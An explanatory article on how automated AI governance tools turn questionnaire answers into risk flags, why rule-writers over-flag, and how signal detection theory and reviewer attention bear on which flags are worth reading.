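# When automated AI risk flags multiply until reviewers stop reading them

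## How does one answer on a form become a list of risks?

AI governance is how an organisation decides which AI systems to build, buy and run, and on what conditions. Much of it happens through forms. Someone who wants to use an AI system answers questions about its data, users and purpose. Software applies if-then rules to the answers and lists things that could go wrong. A person then reads the list and decides which items to act on.

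Organisations automate the step from answer to risk list because catalogues of AI risk have become too long for anyone to remember. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) note that these catalogues range from top-ten lists to thousands of entries, and they doubt that any one member of an organisation will know them all. But with automation, a common answer can bring up a dozen or more risks at once, for one system after another, and the reviewer may come to read them less carefully. In hospitals, where software warns doctors about drug doses and interactions, a declining response among people who receive many alerts is called alert fatigue. Whether governance lists have the same effect depends partly on how people and software compile them.

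### The people and the parts

The system's owner, the product manager or department head who wants it, usually fills in the form. A reviewer, typically an analyst in a risk or compliance team, judges the result. A third person, whose work neither of them sees, writes the rules that turn answers into risks. *Exploring AI Risk and Compliance*, from the American workplace software vendor ServiceNow, gives that job to an administrator, while a business user or owner answers the questions and an analyst checks that the resulting risks apply. The same analyst also maintains the list of standard risks, scores risks, manages policy exceptions and monitors controls, so reading flagged risks is one job among several.

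The tool behind the form draws from a risk library, a standing list of named risks. An organisation can write its own library or start from a vendor's. ServiceNow's *AI Risk and Compliance Content Pack* includes entries on algorithmic bias, cybersecurity threats, data integrity and model drift (the decline in a model's accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from its training data).

A rule connects the form to the library. Each rule has a condition that tests one answer or a combination of answers, and a set of risks that the software attaches whenever the condition is met. Each attached risk is a risk flag, a notice that a named risk may apply to this system. The flag is tentative because the software relies only on the answers.

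Administrators can write these rules without programming. ServiceNow's *Post-assessment automations* describes an If/Then set, which checks conditions in order and acts on the first true one, and a standalone set, which runs on every submission. According to ServiceNow's *Map a risk statement to a question response*, administrators of its privacy product link risks to answers mainly by picking a response and double-clicking the risks that should follow from it.

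### One "Yes", nineteen risks

ServiceNow's *Assessment templates*, in the version of 9 June 2026, works through a single rule. The condition concerns one question on an impact assessment: whether the AI system uses personal data. If the owner answers "Yes", the software attaches 3 control objectives (statements of what a safeguard should achieve, such as "Ensure Data Quality") and 19 risk statements. ServiceNow prints the 19 in one unsorted list. Here they are by subject:

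| Subject | Risks that a "Yes" attaches |
|---|---|
| Protection of data | Privacy violations; data breaches and theft; inadequate data protection; data security |
| Quality and fairness | Data integrity; data bias; algorithmic bias and discrimination |
| The model and attacks on it | Overfitting and underfitting; model drift; model poisoning; adversarial attacks; unauthorised access to models |
| The organisation at large | Regulatory non-compliance; reputational damage; downtime; failure to address ethical standards; unintended consequences; lack of transparency and accountability; lack of transparency and explainability |

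The data-protection risks follow directly from the question, since a system that holds names and addresses can leak them. The link to bias is less direct, and the link to overfitting is harder to find. Overfitting happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new cases, and a model of rainfall can overfit as easily as a model of borrowers. Model poisoning, where an attacker plants corrupt examples in the training data, does not require personal data either, and neither does downtime. Some entries also overlap. Two begin with "lack of transparency", and data security is hard to distinguish from inadequate data protection.

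What happens after the answer takes four steps in ServiceNow's account:

1. The software tests the owner's answers against the rules.
2. It picks out the matching risk statements and control objectives from the library.
3. It attaches them to the assessment record.
4. An analyst reviews the list and marks the assessment "Closed complete", and the software then creates the risk and control records and ties them to the AI system.

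The owner sees little of this. According to ServiceNow's *Perform impact assessment on an AI use case*, some answers are already filled in from the original request, and the owner checks them and updates any that have changed. For the analyst, each flag that survives the review means more work later. ServiceNow's *Assessment templates and risk assessment methodologies* (30 June version) adds a scoring stage in which each identified risk is rated for its likelihood, its impact and the effectiveness of the controls against it.

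All this is a configuration example, which shows administrators how to set up a rule but does not measure how many risks a working rule attaches at any bank or hospital. ServiceNow tells customers to check the trigger conditions and run a test assessment before relying on them. Its *Assessment templates reference* also states that the impact assessment comes with no ready-made mapping rules, so each organisation has to write its own. The documentation is not quite consistent on this point. The instructions for owners limit automatic mapping to the default questionnaire, which suggests that some rules do come ready-made, and the 30 June version drops an earlier note about the missing rules and mentions separate configuration only for custom templates. Either way, administrators writing a first rule are likely to consult the 19-risk example, and some will copy it.

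### Right flags and wrong ones

In an invented example, a retailer wants an assistant that drafts replies to refund requests using customers' names and order histories. The owner answers "Yes" to the question about personal data, which triggers the 19 flags.

A material risk is one that should change what the organisation does about the system under review. If the order histories go to an outside supplier and no contract covers their storage, inadequate data protection is a material risk, because the retailer should get a contract or find another supplier. A false alarm is a flag with no material risk behind it. The overfitting flag is probably a false alarm, because the retailer rents its model and trains nothing.

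A material risk can be missed because the tool doesn't flag it or because the reviewer passes over the flag. For example, the assistant might invent a refund policy, and none of the 19 statements describes that risk, unless you count "unintended consequences", which is broad enough to include any risk. Inadequate data protection is on the list, but it comes eleventh in ServiceNow's printed order, so the reviewer may pass over it after reading about downtime, overfitting and model poisoning.

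A reviewer overrides a flag by dismissing it without doing what it advises. Here the retailer's reviewer would be right to override the overfitting flag and wrong to override the data protection flag, but a count of overrides would not distinguish between them.

"Unintended consequences" is also the clearest example of a generic risk, one worded so broadly that it would fit almost any AI system. "Reputational damage" is another, since either a chatbot or a spreadsheet can embarrass its owner. Generic risks are seldom false, but a flag can be true of a system and still give the reviewer nothing to act on.

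Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues at IBM (2026) count errors of this sort in *LITMUS*, but their test is looser because it scores a tool on whether a risk exists for a given use, not on whether the risk should change a decision. They took 200 pairs of system and risk from a database of AI incidents in which the risk had occurred. They also had ChatGPT write 120 pairs in which the risk should not apply, such as unfair discrimination by a lane-change system that acts only on sensor thresholds. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, missed 1 of the 200 real risks and raised 32 false alarms on the other 120 pairs. When the team reworded the statement to say that the risk was *not* associated with the system, the model missed none of the real risks but raised 55 false alarms.

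The same rewording had the opposite effect on their own tool, which searches published sources for evidence on each pair. Its false alarms fell from 33 to 11 and its misses rose from 4 to 23, although the systems and risks were the same both times.

Tirupathi and colleagues also accept that two equally informed experts can disagree on whether a risk applies, because the judgement includes a choice about which harms to consider. Calling something "material", a "false alarm" or a "miss" is therefore always a judgement, and anyone who measures these has to say whose judgement they used.

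### Starting from the risk instead

In ServiceNow's example, the administrator starts from an answer and collects the risks that might go with it. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM Research started from the risks instead. They took five from the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's risk library: hallucination (false output presented as fact), toxic output, prompt injection (hostile instructions in a model's input), restrictions on a model's use, and personal information in data. A panel of five AI risk researchers, including one of the paper's authors, listed 14 conditions under which a risk should count as possible, between one and five per risk. The team then turned each condition into one or more questions.

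Each condition is a small causal argument. The one for prompt injection holds that a malicious user who can prompt the model may be able to force unexpected output from it. Three questions test for this:

- Will the input include content from people?
- Could the users include malicious outsiders?
- Could those outsiders send inputs and see the output?

The paper's example is a question-answering assistant in the visitor centre of a tourist attraction. Anybody can walk up, type something and read the reply, so all three answers are "yes" and the risk is flagged. If only staff could use the assistant, the answer about outsiders would be "no" and this condition would fail. A reviewer can trace this flag to a reason, but can't do the same for "Model Poisoning" flagged under a question about personal data.

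Each result is only a "potential risk", which is likely on the available information but still needs someone to verify it. A gap in the model's documentation can be enough to raise one. To help with that later review, the form for project owners has five further questions that don't trigger any risks, on matters such as the problem to be solved, the expected users and the people the AI's output may affect. There are three forms for three stages of a project, so that an owner answers questions about the use and a data scientist answers questions about the model's training data.

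This design can still produce a long list of risks. One of the five conditions for hallucination holds whenever people supply some of the input and the project uses a generative model, which is true of nearly every chatbot. Even a well-argued condition can therefore catch almost everything. The conditions also take a lot of work to write. At the panel's rate of nearly three conditions per risk, a library of 50 risks would need about 140 conditions, each requiring expert thought, while ServiceNow's example covers 19 risks with one condition. Piorkowski and colleagues illustrate their design with a worked example, but they did not try it on reviewers or count the flags it would raise across a real set of projects.

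### Other ways to get from answers to risks

IBM's commercial governance product, watsonx.governance, also has three questionnaires. In *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance with the new Model Risk Evaluation*, Cassagnol and Hind give sample risks for each: prompt injection for the use case, uncertain data provenance for the model, and hallucination for the two in combination. All three questionnaires are predefined, according to IBM's *Solution components in Governance console*, and staff can add further risks by hand. Under IBM's *Completing a risk assessment* (December 2024), risk owners must approve every listed risk or set it to "Not applicable" before the project can move to its next stage.

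*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes a research prototype from the same company that uses a language model instead of fixed rules. The owner types a short description of the intended use, and the model drafts the questionnaire answers, links them to risks and grades each risk High, Medium or Low. The grades at least give the reviewer an order to read in, though that order is only as good as the model's grading.

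TrustArc, which sells privacy software, gives each system a single risk level instead of a list of risks. According to its *AI Inherent Risk*, the software counts risk factors across fields such as the kinds of data, the people the data describe and the volume. For a system that uses AI for an AI-related purpose, zero factors means low risk, one means medium, and two or more mean high. The score is labeled "Needs Review" until a user confirms or changes it, and the level determines which questionnaire the software recommends next. A single level is quicker to read than 19 names, but the reviewer learns much less from it about what might go wrong.

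Compliance software multiplies answers in a similar way. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines two EU-funded platforms that copy one answer, with its supporting evidence, to every linked question. It estimates the number of resulting claims as 1 + *k*(*F* − 1), where *F* is the number of regulatory frameworks in force and *k* is the average number of links per question across frameworks. With four frameworks and three links, one answer becomes ten claims of compliance. The paper analyses the platforms' design and code but does not study their users. Nobody has to read the copied claims, because they are assurances, but someone has to read a risk flag, because it raises a doubt.

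### The volume from one question

Suppose an organisation reviews 200 AI systems a year and 180 of the owners answer "Yes" to the personal-data question. Also suppose its administrator has copied ServiceNow's example as printed, and a reviewer needs three minutes per flag. Apart from the 19, these numbers are illustrative.

The rule then produces 180 × 19 = 3,420 flags a year. At three minutes each, they take 171 hours to review, a little over four weeks of one person's full-time work. That is 57 minutes per system, which some organisations would consider time well spent on any system that handles personal data. But those hours cover only one question. Every other rule adds flags equal to the number of systems it catches multiplied by the number of risks attached to it. Four more rules of the same size and frequency would bring the total to 17,100 flags and 855 hours, roughly half of a working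 year, unless the software merges duplicates.

The 180 lists are also identical, with the same 19 risk names whether the system is the refund assistant or a tool that ranks job applicants. A reviewer who has read one list learns nothing new from the others.

Three minutes per flag is the least certain number in this calculation. It allows the reviewer time to look something up in the owner's answers and think about it. At twenty seconds per flag, the same 3,420 flags take 19 hours. The record looks much the same whether the reviewer chose "Not applicable" after three minutes' thought or after a glance.

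## Why do the people who write the rules flag so much?

The person who writes a rule bears almost none of the burden of a needless flag. Suppose an administrator is deciding whether to keep model poisoning on the list of risks that follows a "Yes" about personal data. Keeping it takes the administrator no effort, but it takes the reviewer nine hours a year, using the earlier illustrative figures of 180 systems a year and three minutes per flag. Nobody will investigate those wasted hours. But if the administrator deletes the risk and an attacker later corrupts one system's training data, an inquiry will find that the tool never flagged the risk and that somebody took it off the list.

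Flagging a risk also shifts responsibility from the administrator to the reviewer. If model poisoning is on the list and a reviewer marks it "Not applicable", a later failure looks like the reviewer's fault. An administrator who is unsure therefore has good reason to add the risk. This argument rests on incentives rather than observation of administrators at work, but much of the material they work from also encourages them to add risks.

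### Where the extra risks come from

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises project teams to look for "as many potential scenarios as possible, however unlikely they may seem". It lists questions in nine categories, from financial loss to harm to people and the environment, and describes the questions as only a starting point. This is sensible advice for specialists discussing one system they know. It works less well for an administrator writing rules, because a far-fetched scenario that a team would discuss once and drop becomes a flag on every system that meets the rule's condition.

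Missing documentation also leads to flags. Piorkowski and colleagues accept "Not found in the documentation" as an answer to their questions about training data. If the documentation doesn't mention screening for toxic content and there are no benchmark results, they would flag toxic output because there is "no evidence to the contrary". They leave the final choice to the organisation, based on its tolerance for risk.

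The caution is understandable, but suppliers of large models usually keep their training data private, so the documents will often lack details about it. The resulting flag is more about the supplier's paperwork than the project under review. If 40 projects use the same model, one gap in its documentation can produce 40 identical flags. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that an organisation could avoid this by assessing a model's own risks once and reusing the result.

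*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. It had 1,612 entries in April 2025, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), and is still growing. Some entries probably repeat each other, since Slattery and colleagues point out that people use different words for the same concerns.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) matches leakage of personal information to risks in seven outside frameworks, with four exact matches, two close ones and one narrower one. Because the frameworks overlap, an administrator who pasted all seven into one library could get up to seven flags for one leak.

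An organisation can use software to combine the lists more carefully. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM tools that record which entries in different taxonomies correspond, such as "hallucination" in IBM's list and "confabulation" in the list from NIST, the US standards agency. The organisation can use those links to merge duplicates or to add every related entry, and the administrator's incentives favour the longer list.

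### A model of crying wolf

Banks face a similar choice when they decide which transfers to report as possible money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, gave the first formal analysis of that choice. His model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single transfer that is either legal or criminal. It runs as follows:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is right more often than wrong.
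2. The bank decides whether to report the transfer. Each report costs it a fixed amount.
3. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering and the bank had not reported the transfer, the bank pays a fine.

The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer. With a low signal in hand, it therefore compares the cost of a report, *c*, with the fine it can expect if it stays silent, and it reports when

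*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that a transfer with a low signal is criminal, *I* is the chance that investigators uncover the truth about an unreported transfer, and *F* is the fine. A large enough *F* makes reporting cheaper than not reporting, however small *q* is.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 transfers are criminal, and the bank's signal is right nine times in ten. The signal is high for 180 transfers, 90 of them criminal, and low for the other 820, of which 10 are criminal. A report costs $100, and investigators uncover the truth about 2% of unreported transfers. For each of the 820, the chance of a fine is then 1 in 4,100, so the bank leaves them unreported as long as the fine is below $410,000 and reports all 1,000 transfers if it is higher.

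In the model, the government does best by investigating in proportion to the chance of crime, which gives these results:

| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are criminal | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that investigators uncover the truth about a reported transfer | 82% | 16.4% |
| Criminal transfers prosecuted, out of 100 | 74 | 16 |

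The total investigative effort is the same in both columns. In the second, the government spreads it evenly because the reports no longer help it decide where to look. It catches 16, the same number it would catch if the bank reported nothing.

A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs $50 per transfer, this bank would not monitor its transfers at all for a fine below about $38,000. As the fine increases, prosecutions therefore rise and then fall back to their starting level. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve that shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate goes up. He also finds that the right fine gets smaller as laundering gets more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes harder, which already raises the bank's chance of being caught.

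### The evidence from banking

Takáts supports the model with American data from 1996 to 2004, starting with the year the United States introduced suspicious activity reports. Penalties rose steeply. Those from FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, went from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999, then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", meaning that banks were reporting transactions whether or not they looked suspicious.

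All this fits the model but doesn't prove it. The same years included the attacks of September 2001 and the passage of the Patriot Act, so a handful of annual totals can't separate the effect of fines from everything else that changed. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his policy ideas as suggestions for debate.

A later Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), used a stronger method, based on detailed records of inspections and of the reports banks filed before and after them. It found that banks reported more after an inspection, especially when the authority followed it up, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on the people who raise alarms can therefore produce useful alarms too. This is compatible with Takáts's finding if the Italian banks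 were still on the rising part of the curve.

Takáts's most unusual remedy is to charge banks for each report. Every report makes the others less informative, and a fee would make the bank pay for that. In the example above, a fee of $400 would raise the cost of a report to $500, and the bank would then report everything only if the fine exceeded about $2 million. The authorities could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change behaviour, not raise revenue. He also suggests lower fines, and a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record.

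### How far the model fits AI governance

The closest match is in how easy it is to raise an alarm. Takáts shows that if reporting costs a bank too little compared with monitoring, no fine works well, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. He warned that technology would probably make reports cheaper. Someone writing a governance rule can add a risk with a double-click, and the software then repeats it on every matching system with no further effort.

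Like a bank's report, a flag also doesn't show how likely the risk is. The administrator may think model poisoning is unlikely and inadequate data protection is likely, but ServiceNow's 19-risk example lists both by name only. Blame is one-sided in both settings, though administrators face criticism from colleagues rather than fines of millions of dollars. How strongly that criticism affects them is unknown.

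The comparison with banks fits less well in two respects. A bank examines each transfer, while the administrator writes a rule before seeing any of the systems it will catch, so the organisation can expect the administrator to write narrower conditions but not to judge each case. The reviewer also has more information than the government in Takáts's model, because they can read the owner's answers and spot a false alarm, such as the overfitting flag on the refund assistant. A long list of flags may therefore be more informative than a bank's report on every customer.

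The government in Takáts's model never gets tired. It knows exactly how diluted the reports are and divides its effort accordingly. Information is still lost, so any fatigue among reviewers would add to that loss.

Charging for flags would be easier inside one organisation than across a banking industry. Management could, for example, deduct the reviewing hours from the budget of the team that maintains the rules. The model poisoning flag would then take nine of that team's hours a year, giving its members a reason to ask whether the risk belonged under a question about personal data. However, they might also drop rare but serious risks to save time, which is why Takáts keeps a penalty for failing to report alongside the fee.

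### What the EU AI Act requires

Administrators may also believe that the law obliges them to list everything. The EU's AI Act requires a risk management system for "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The first required step in *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, is to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The next is to estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.

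Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's design or through adequate technical information. The article excludes reputational damage to the company and most downtime, unless an outage would put someone's health, safety or rights at risk. It also requires a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a list of risks alone would not satisfy it.

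Even so, other people will judge what was "reasonably foreseeable" after something has gone wrong, when most things look foreseeable. A cautious administrator could therefore decide that it is safest to read the phrase as widely as possible.

Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the article applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until 1 August 2027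 to publish guidance on combining Article 9 with the risk procedures that other EU laws require.

### The case for a long first list

A long list is a reasonable way to start if somebody then shortens it. A reviewer can strike out a false alarm later but may never think of a risk that nobody listed. The UK toolkit takes this approach. After the wide search, the team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, multiplies the two scores and compares the result with the level of risk the organisation has agreed to tolerate. It can then avoid the risk, reduce it, pass it to someone better placed to manage it, or accept it.

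However, scoring can only partly narrow the list, because the lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5%. A catastrophe with a 4% chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance both score 1 × 5 = 5. The team has to use its own judgement to tell remote scenarios from absurd ones among those listed "however unlikely".

A complete register is also useful in an audit. Bagehorn and colleagues note that an organisation can document the risks that don't apply to a system, to help demonstrate how it governs risk. If the register lists model poisoning with a reason for dismissing it, an auditor can see that the organisation considered the risk and didn't just overlook it.

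Both arguments depend on the reviewer carrying out the later step carefully, which can take much more work than reading a name and picking a response. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's input and checked whether it would reveal them. It did so in 0% of trials when they only asked, in 51% when the input also included one example of such a disclosure, and in 84% when it included three. A reviewer who stopped after the first test would have dismissed the risk, and the register would have included a test result supporting that decision.

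## When is a flag worth a reviewer's time?

Such thorough checks take time, so a reviewer with a long list has to decide which flags deserve one. Signal detection theory offers a way to decide. It began in the 1950s as a theory of detecting electronic signals in noise, and psychologists later applied it to human judgement. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) extends it to any yes-or-no question that comes up repeatedly, such as whether a patient has cancer or whether a tax return justifies an audit. Whether a risk is material to an AI system is another such question.

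Take prompt injection, and suppose an organisation reviews 1,000 AI systems over five years. In 50 of them prompt injection is a material risk, which makes the base rate 5%. The administrator is choosing between two rules:

- The generic rule flags prompt injection whenever people supply some of the input.
- The specific rule flags it when outsiders can send text to the system and the system can also read confidential records or take actions.

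The refund assistant meets both conditions, since customers write the requests and the assistant can see order histories. Each rule has four possible outcomes, with these invented numbers:

| | Generic rule | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Material and flagged (hit) | 45 | 40 |
| Material but not flagged (miss) | 5 | 10 |
| Not material but flagged (false alarm) | 760 | 95 |
| Not material and not flagged (correct rejection) | 190 | 855 |

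The hit rate is the share of material cases that a rule flags, here 90% for the generic rule and 80% for the specific one. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 950 systems that it flags, here 80% for the generic rule and 10% for the specific one. An administrator who looked only at the hit rate would choose the generic rule. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded a high hit rate and set no limit on false alarms.

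### Better evidence or a different threshold

Errors occur because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with eye pressure, which doctors measure to detect glaucoma. In their simplified figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to choose a threshold, say 30, and treat every eye at or above it as diseased. Lowering the threshold to 20 would find more glaucoma but also alarm more healthy people. To reduce both errors at once, the doctor needs a test whose readings for healthy and diseased eyes overlap less.

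In their mammogram illustration, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 of the cancers but wrongly alarms 50 of the healthy women.

If you plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, you get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the radiologist never raises an alarm, to the top right, where the radiologist always does. Changing the threshold only moves you along the curve, while better evidence lifts the curve towards the top left, where there are hits and no false alarms. A test no better than guessing gives a straight diagonal line.

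The usual measure of discrimination is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence in material cases and in other cases, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the detector can't tell the two groups apart. If the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, the generic rule has a *d′* of 0.44 and the specific rule 2.12, so changing the generic rule's threshold can't make it discriminate as well as the specific rule. Tightening the generic rule until its false-alarm rate fell to 10% would reduce its hit rate to 20%. Loosening the specific rule until its hit rate reached 90% would raise its false-alarm rate only to 20%.

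The same arithmetic helps explain why rewording a statement gave Tirupathi and colleagues' tool fewer false alarms but more misses. Its *d′* works out at about 2.7 before the change and 2.5 after, so the rewording mostly moved the threshold and hardly affected how well the tool separated real risks from false ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models that accept or reject recommendations, notes that a judge can become more accurate by seeing flaws better or just by becoming more suspicious. The remedy for a poor accuracy score depends on whether the judge's ability to see flaws or its level of suspicion has changed, and a single score can't separate the two.

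### How much a flag changes the odds

A reviewer looking at a flag needs to know how likely the risk is to be material now that the flag is there. This is the positive predictive value. Of the generic rule's 805 flags, 45 are right, or 5.6%. Of the specific rule's 135 flags, 40 are right, or 29.6%. For a base rate *p*, hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, Bayes's rule gives the general formula:

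Positive predictive value = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The likelihood ratio, *H* divided by *F*, measures how far a flag should change the reviewer's mind. A flag with a ratio of 1 carries no information. The ratio is 1.125 for the generic rule and 8 for the specific one. Multiplying the odds before the flag by the ratio gives the odds after it. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so a generic flag raises them to 1.125 to 19 and a specific flag raises them to 8 to 19, which are the same 5.6% and 29.6% as before.

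The specific rule is more informative than the generic one even when it doesn't raise a flag. Prompt injection is material in 10 of the 865 systems the specific rule leaves unflagged (1.2%), compared with 5 of the 195 the generic rule leaves unflagged (2.6%). The specific rule still misses twice as many material risks in total, because it leaves so many more systems unflagged.

Predictive value also depends on the base rate where the organisation uses the rule. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the specific rule's flags would be right 3.9% of the time at a base rate of 0.5%, and 67% of the time at a base rate of 20%. So an organisation that copies a good rule from a vendor or competitor can't assume the flags will be right as often.

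Swets and colleagues describe this problem in HIV testing. Manufacturers set the tests' thresholds for screening donated blood and didn't change them when clinics began using the same tests to diagnose people. The infection rate ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Based on those rates alone, the best threshold would be a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the donors and near 1 for the clinic visitors.

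### Setting the threshold by cost

A flag with a 5.6% chance of being right may still be worth raising if a miss would do enough damage. The best threshold follows from comparing two expected costs:

1. Let *P* be the probability that the risk is material, given the evidence.
2. Raising a flag wastes the cost of a false alarm if the risk is not material, so its expected cost is (1 − *P*) × cost of false alarm.
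3. Staying silent incurs the cost of a miss if the risk is material, so its expected cost is *P* × cost of miss.
4. Raising the flag is cheaper when the odds, *P* / (1 − *P*), are greater than cost of false alarm / cost of miss.
5. Those odds equal the odds before the flag, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The tool should therefore raise a flag if

Likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

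Swets and colleagues credit the full formula, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions, to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954.

At a base rate of 5%, the first term is 19. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1.9, so the specific rule passes and the generic rule fails. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the threshold drops to 0.19 and even the generic rule passes. The totals for all 1,000 systems, in units of one false alarm, are:

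| | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 500 | 5,000 |
| Generic rule | 810 | 1,260 |
| Specific rule | 195 | 1,095 |
| Flag on every system | 950 | 950 |

When the loss from a miss is 10, the generic rule is worse than having no flags. When the loss is 100, the policy with the lowest total loss is to flag prompt injection on all 1,000 systems without using the rules, because even a system that the specific rule leaves unflagged has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, above the threshold of 0.19.

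The calculation appears to support the cautious administrator, but it assumes that the reviewer reads the thousandth flag as carefully as the first and catches every material risk on the list. It also assigns a fixed cost to each false alarm, as if the organisation could always buy more attention of the same quality, and leaves out any effect that one flag has on how people read the next. If attention is limited or declining, those 950 false alarms would cost more than the table shows.

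Used in reverse, the formula also shows that anyone who keeps the generic rule is implicitly treating a miss as at least 17 times as bad as a false alarm.

In two experiments reported in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked participants to adjust the threshold of a fault detector in a simulated quality-control task. No group found the best setting, but participants who knew the detector's predictive values came closest. The equivalent for an administrator would be a note, beside the generic rule, that about 1 in 18 of its flags matters.

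### The reviewer as a second detector

The calculation so far leaves out the person who has to act on the flag. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor and its human operator as a single system with two detectors. Designers usually chose the threshold that worked best for the automated monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best for the whole system, and that designers could make large gains by accounting for the operator's workload.

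A simplified version needs only one multiplication. The organisation catches a material risk if the tool flags it and the reviewer then reads the flag with care, so

Share of material risks caught = hit rate × share of flags read with care

Suppose the reviewer carefully reads 10% of generic flags and 70% of specific ones. The reviewer then catches 90% × 10% = 9% of material risks under the generic rule and 80% × 70% = 56% under the specific rule. Out of 50 material risks, that is 4 or 5 under the generic rule and 28 under the specific one.

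The two reading rates are assumptions, but they imply similar amounts of work for the reviewer. Ten per cent of the 805 generic flags is about 80, and 70% of the 135 specific flags is about 95. At three minutes each, the reviewer would spend four hours on the generic flags or a little under five on the specific ones. To catch 56% of the risks with the generic rule, the reviewer would have to read about 500 flags carefully, which would take 25 hours.

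This changes the earlier result for a miss that costs 100. If only 10% of flags get a careful reading, and a quick dismissal costs nothing, flagging every system costs 4,595 instead of 950, barely less than the 5,000 for flagging none. The generic rule costs 4,626, and the specific rule, with 70% of its flags read carefully, costs 2,267.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar two-stage process, in which AI flags mistakes in payments from SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and staff correct them. When staff reviewed only the flagged cases, perfect detection and perfect correction each brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. When the staff's success rate was 60% instead of 80%, only 17 reached it. But the simulation assumes that 80% of flags are right and that staff do equally well at any volume, so it can't show how a large number of poor flags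 would affect them.

The multiplication assumes that reviewers choose which flags to read at random. A reviewer who can tell from a glance at the system's description which ones matter will do better than 9%. But the reviewer and the rule may miss the same problems. Sorkin and Woods allow for this by treating the information that reaches the operator and the monitor as partly correlated. In AI governance the correlation could be strong, because the reviewer and the rule both rely on the owner's answers. If the owner wrongly states that outsiders can't reach the system, the specific rule won't raise a flag, and a reviewer who reads only the form won't notice the problem either.

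*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that, in theory, a reviewer should apply a different threshold for acting when there is an alert than when there is none. Botzer and colleagues add that the gap between the two thresholds should grow with the alert's validity. A specific flag should greatly reduce the further evidence a reviewer needs before acting, while a generic flag should barely reduce it. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) shows that people who give an alert the wrong weight may perform worse than they would without it.

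Reviewers also apply their own thresholds. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using electrical currents. Swets and colleagues report that false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100% on the same specimens. An organisation that carefully sets the threshold in its software but lets its analysts choose their own controls only part of the system.

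### When ignoring a flag makes sense

Careful reading pays when

Positive predictive value × gain from catching a material risk > cost of reading

At three minutes a flag, a reviewer needs an average of 54 minutes to find one material risk using generic flags, or 10 minutes using specific ones. Reviewing systems at random would take 60 minutes per risk, so generic flags save the reviewer six minutes for each risk found.

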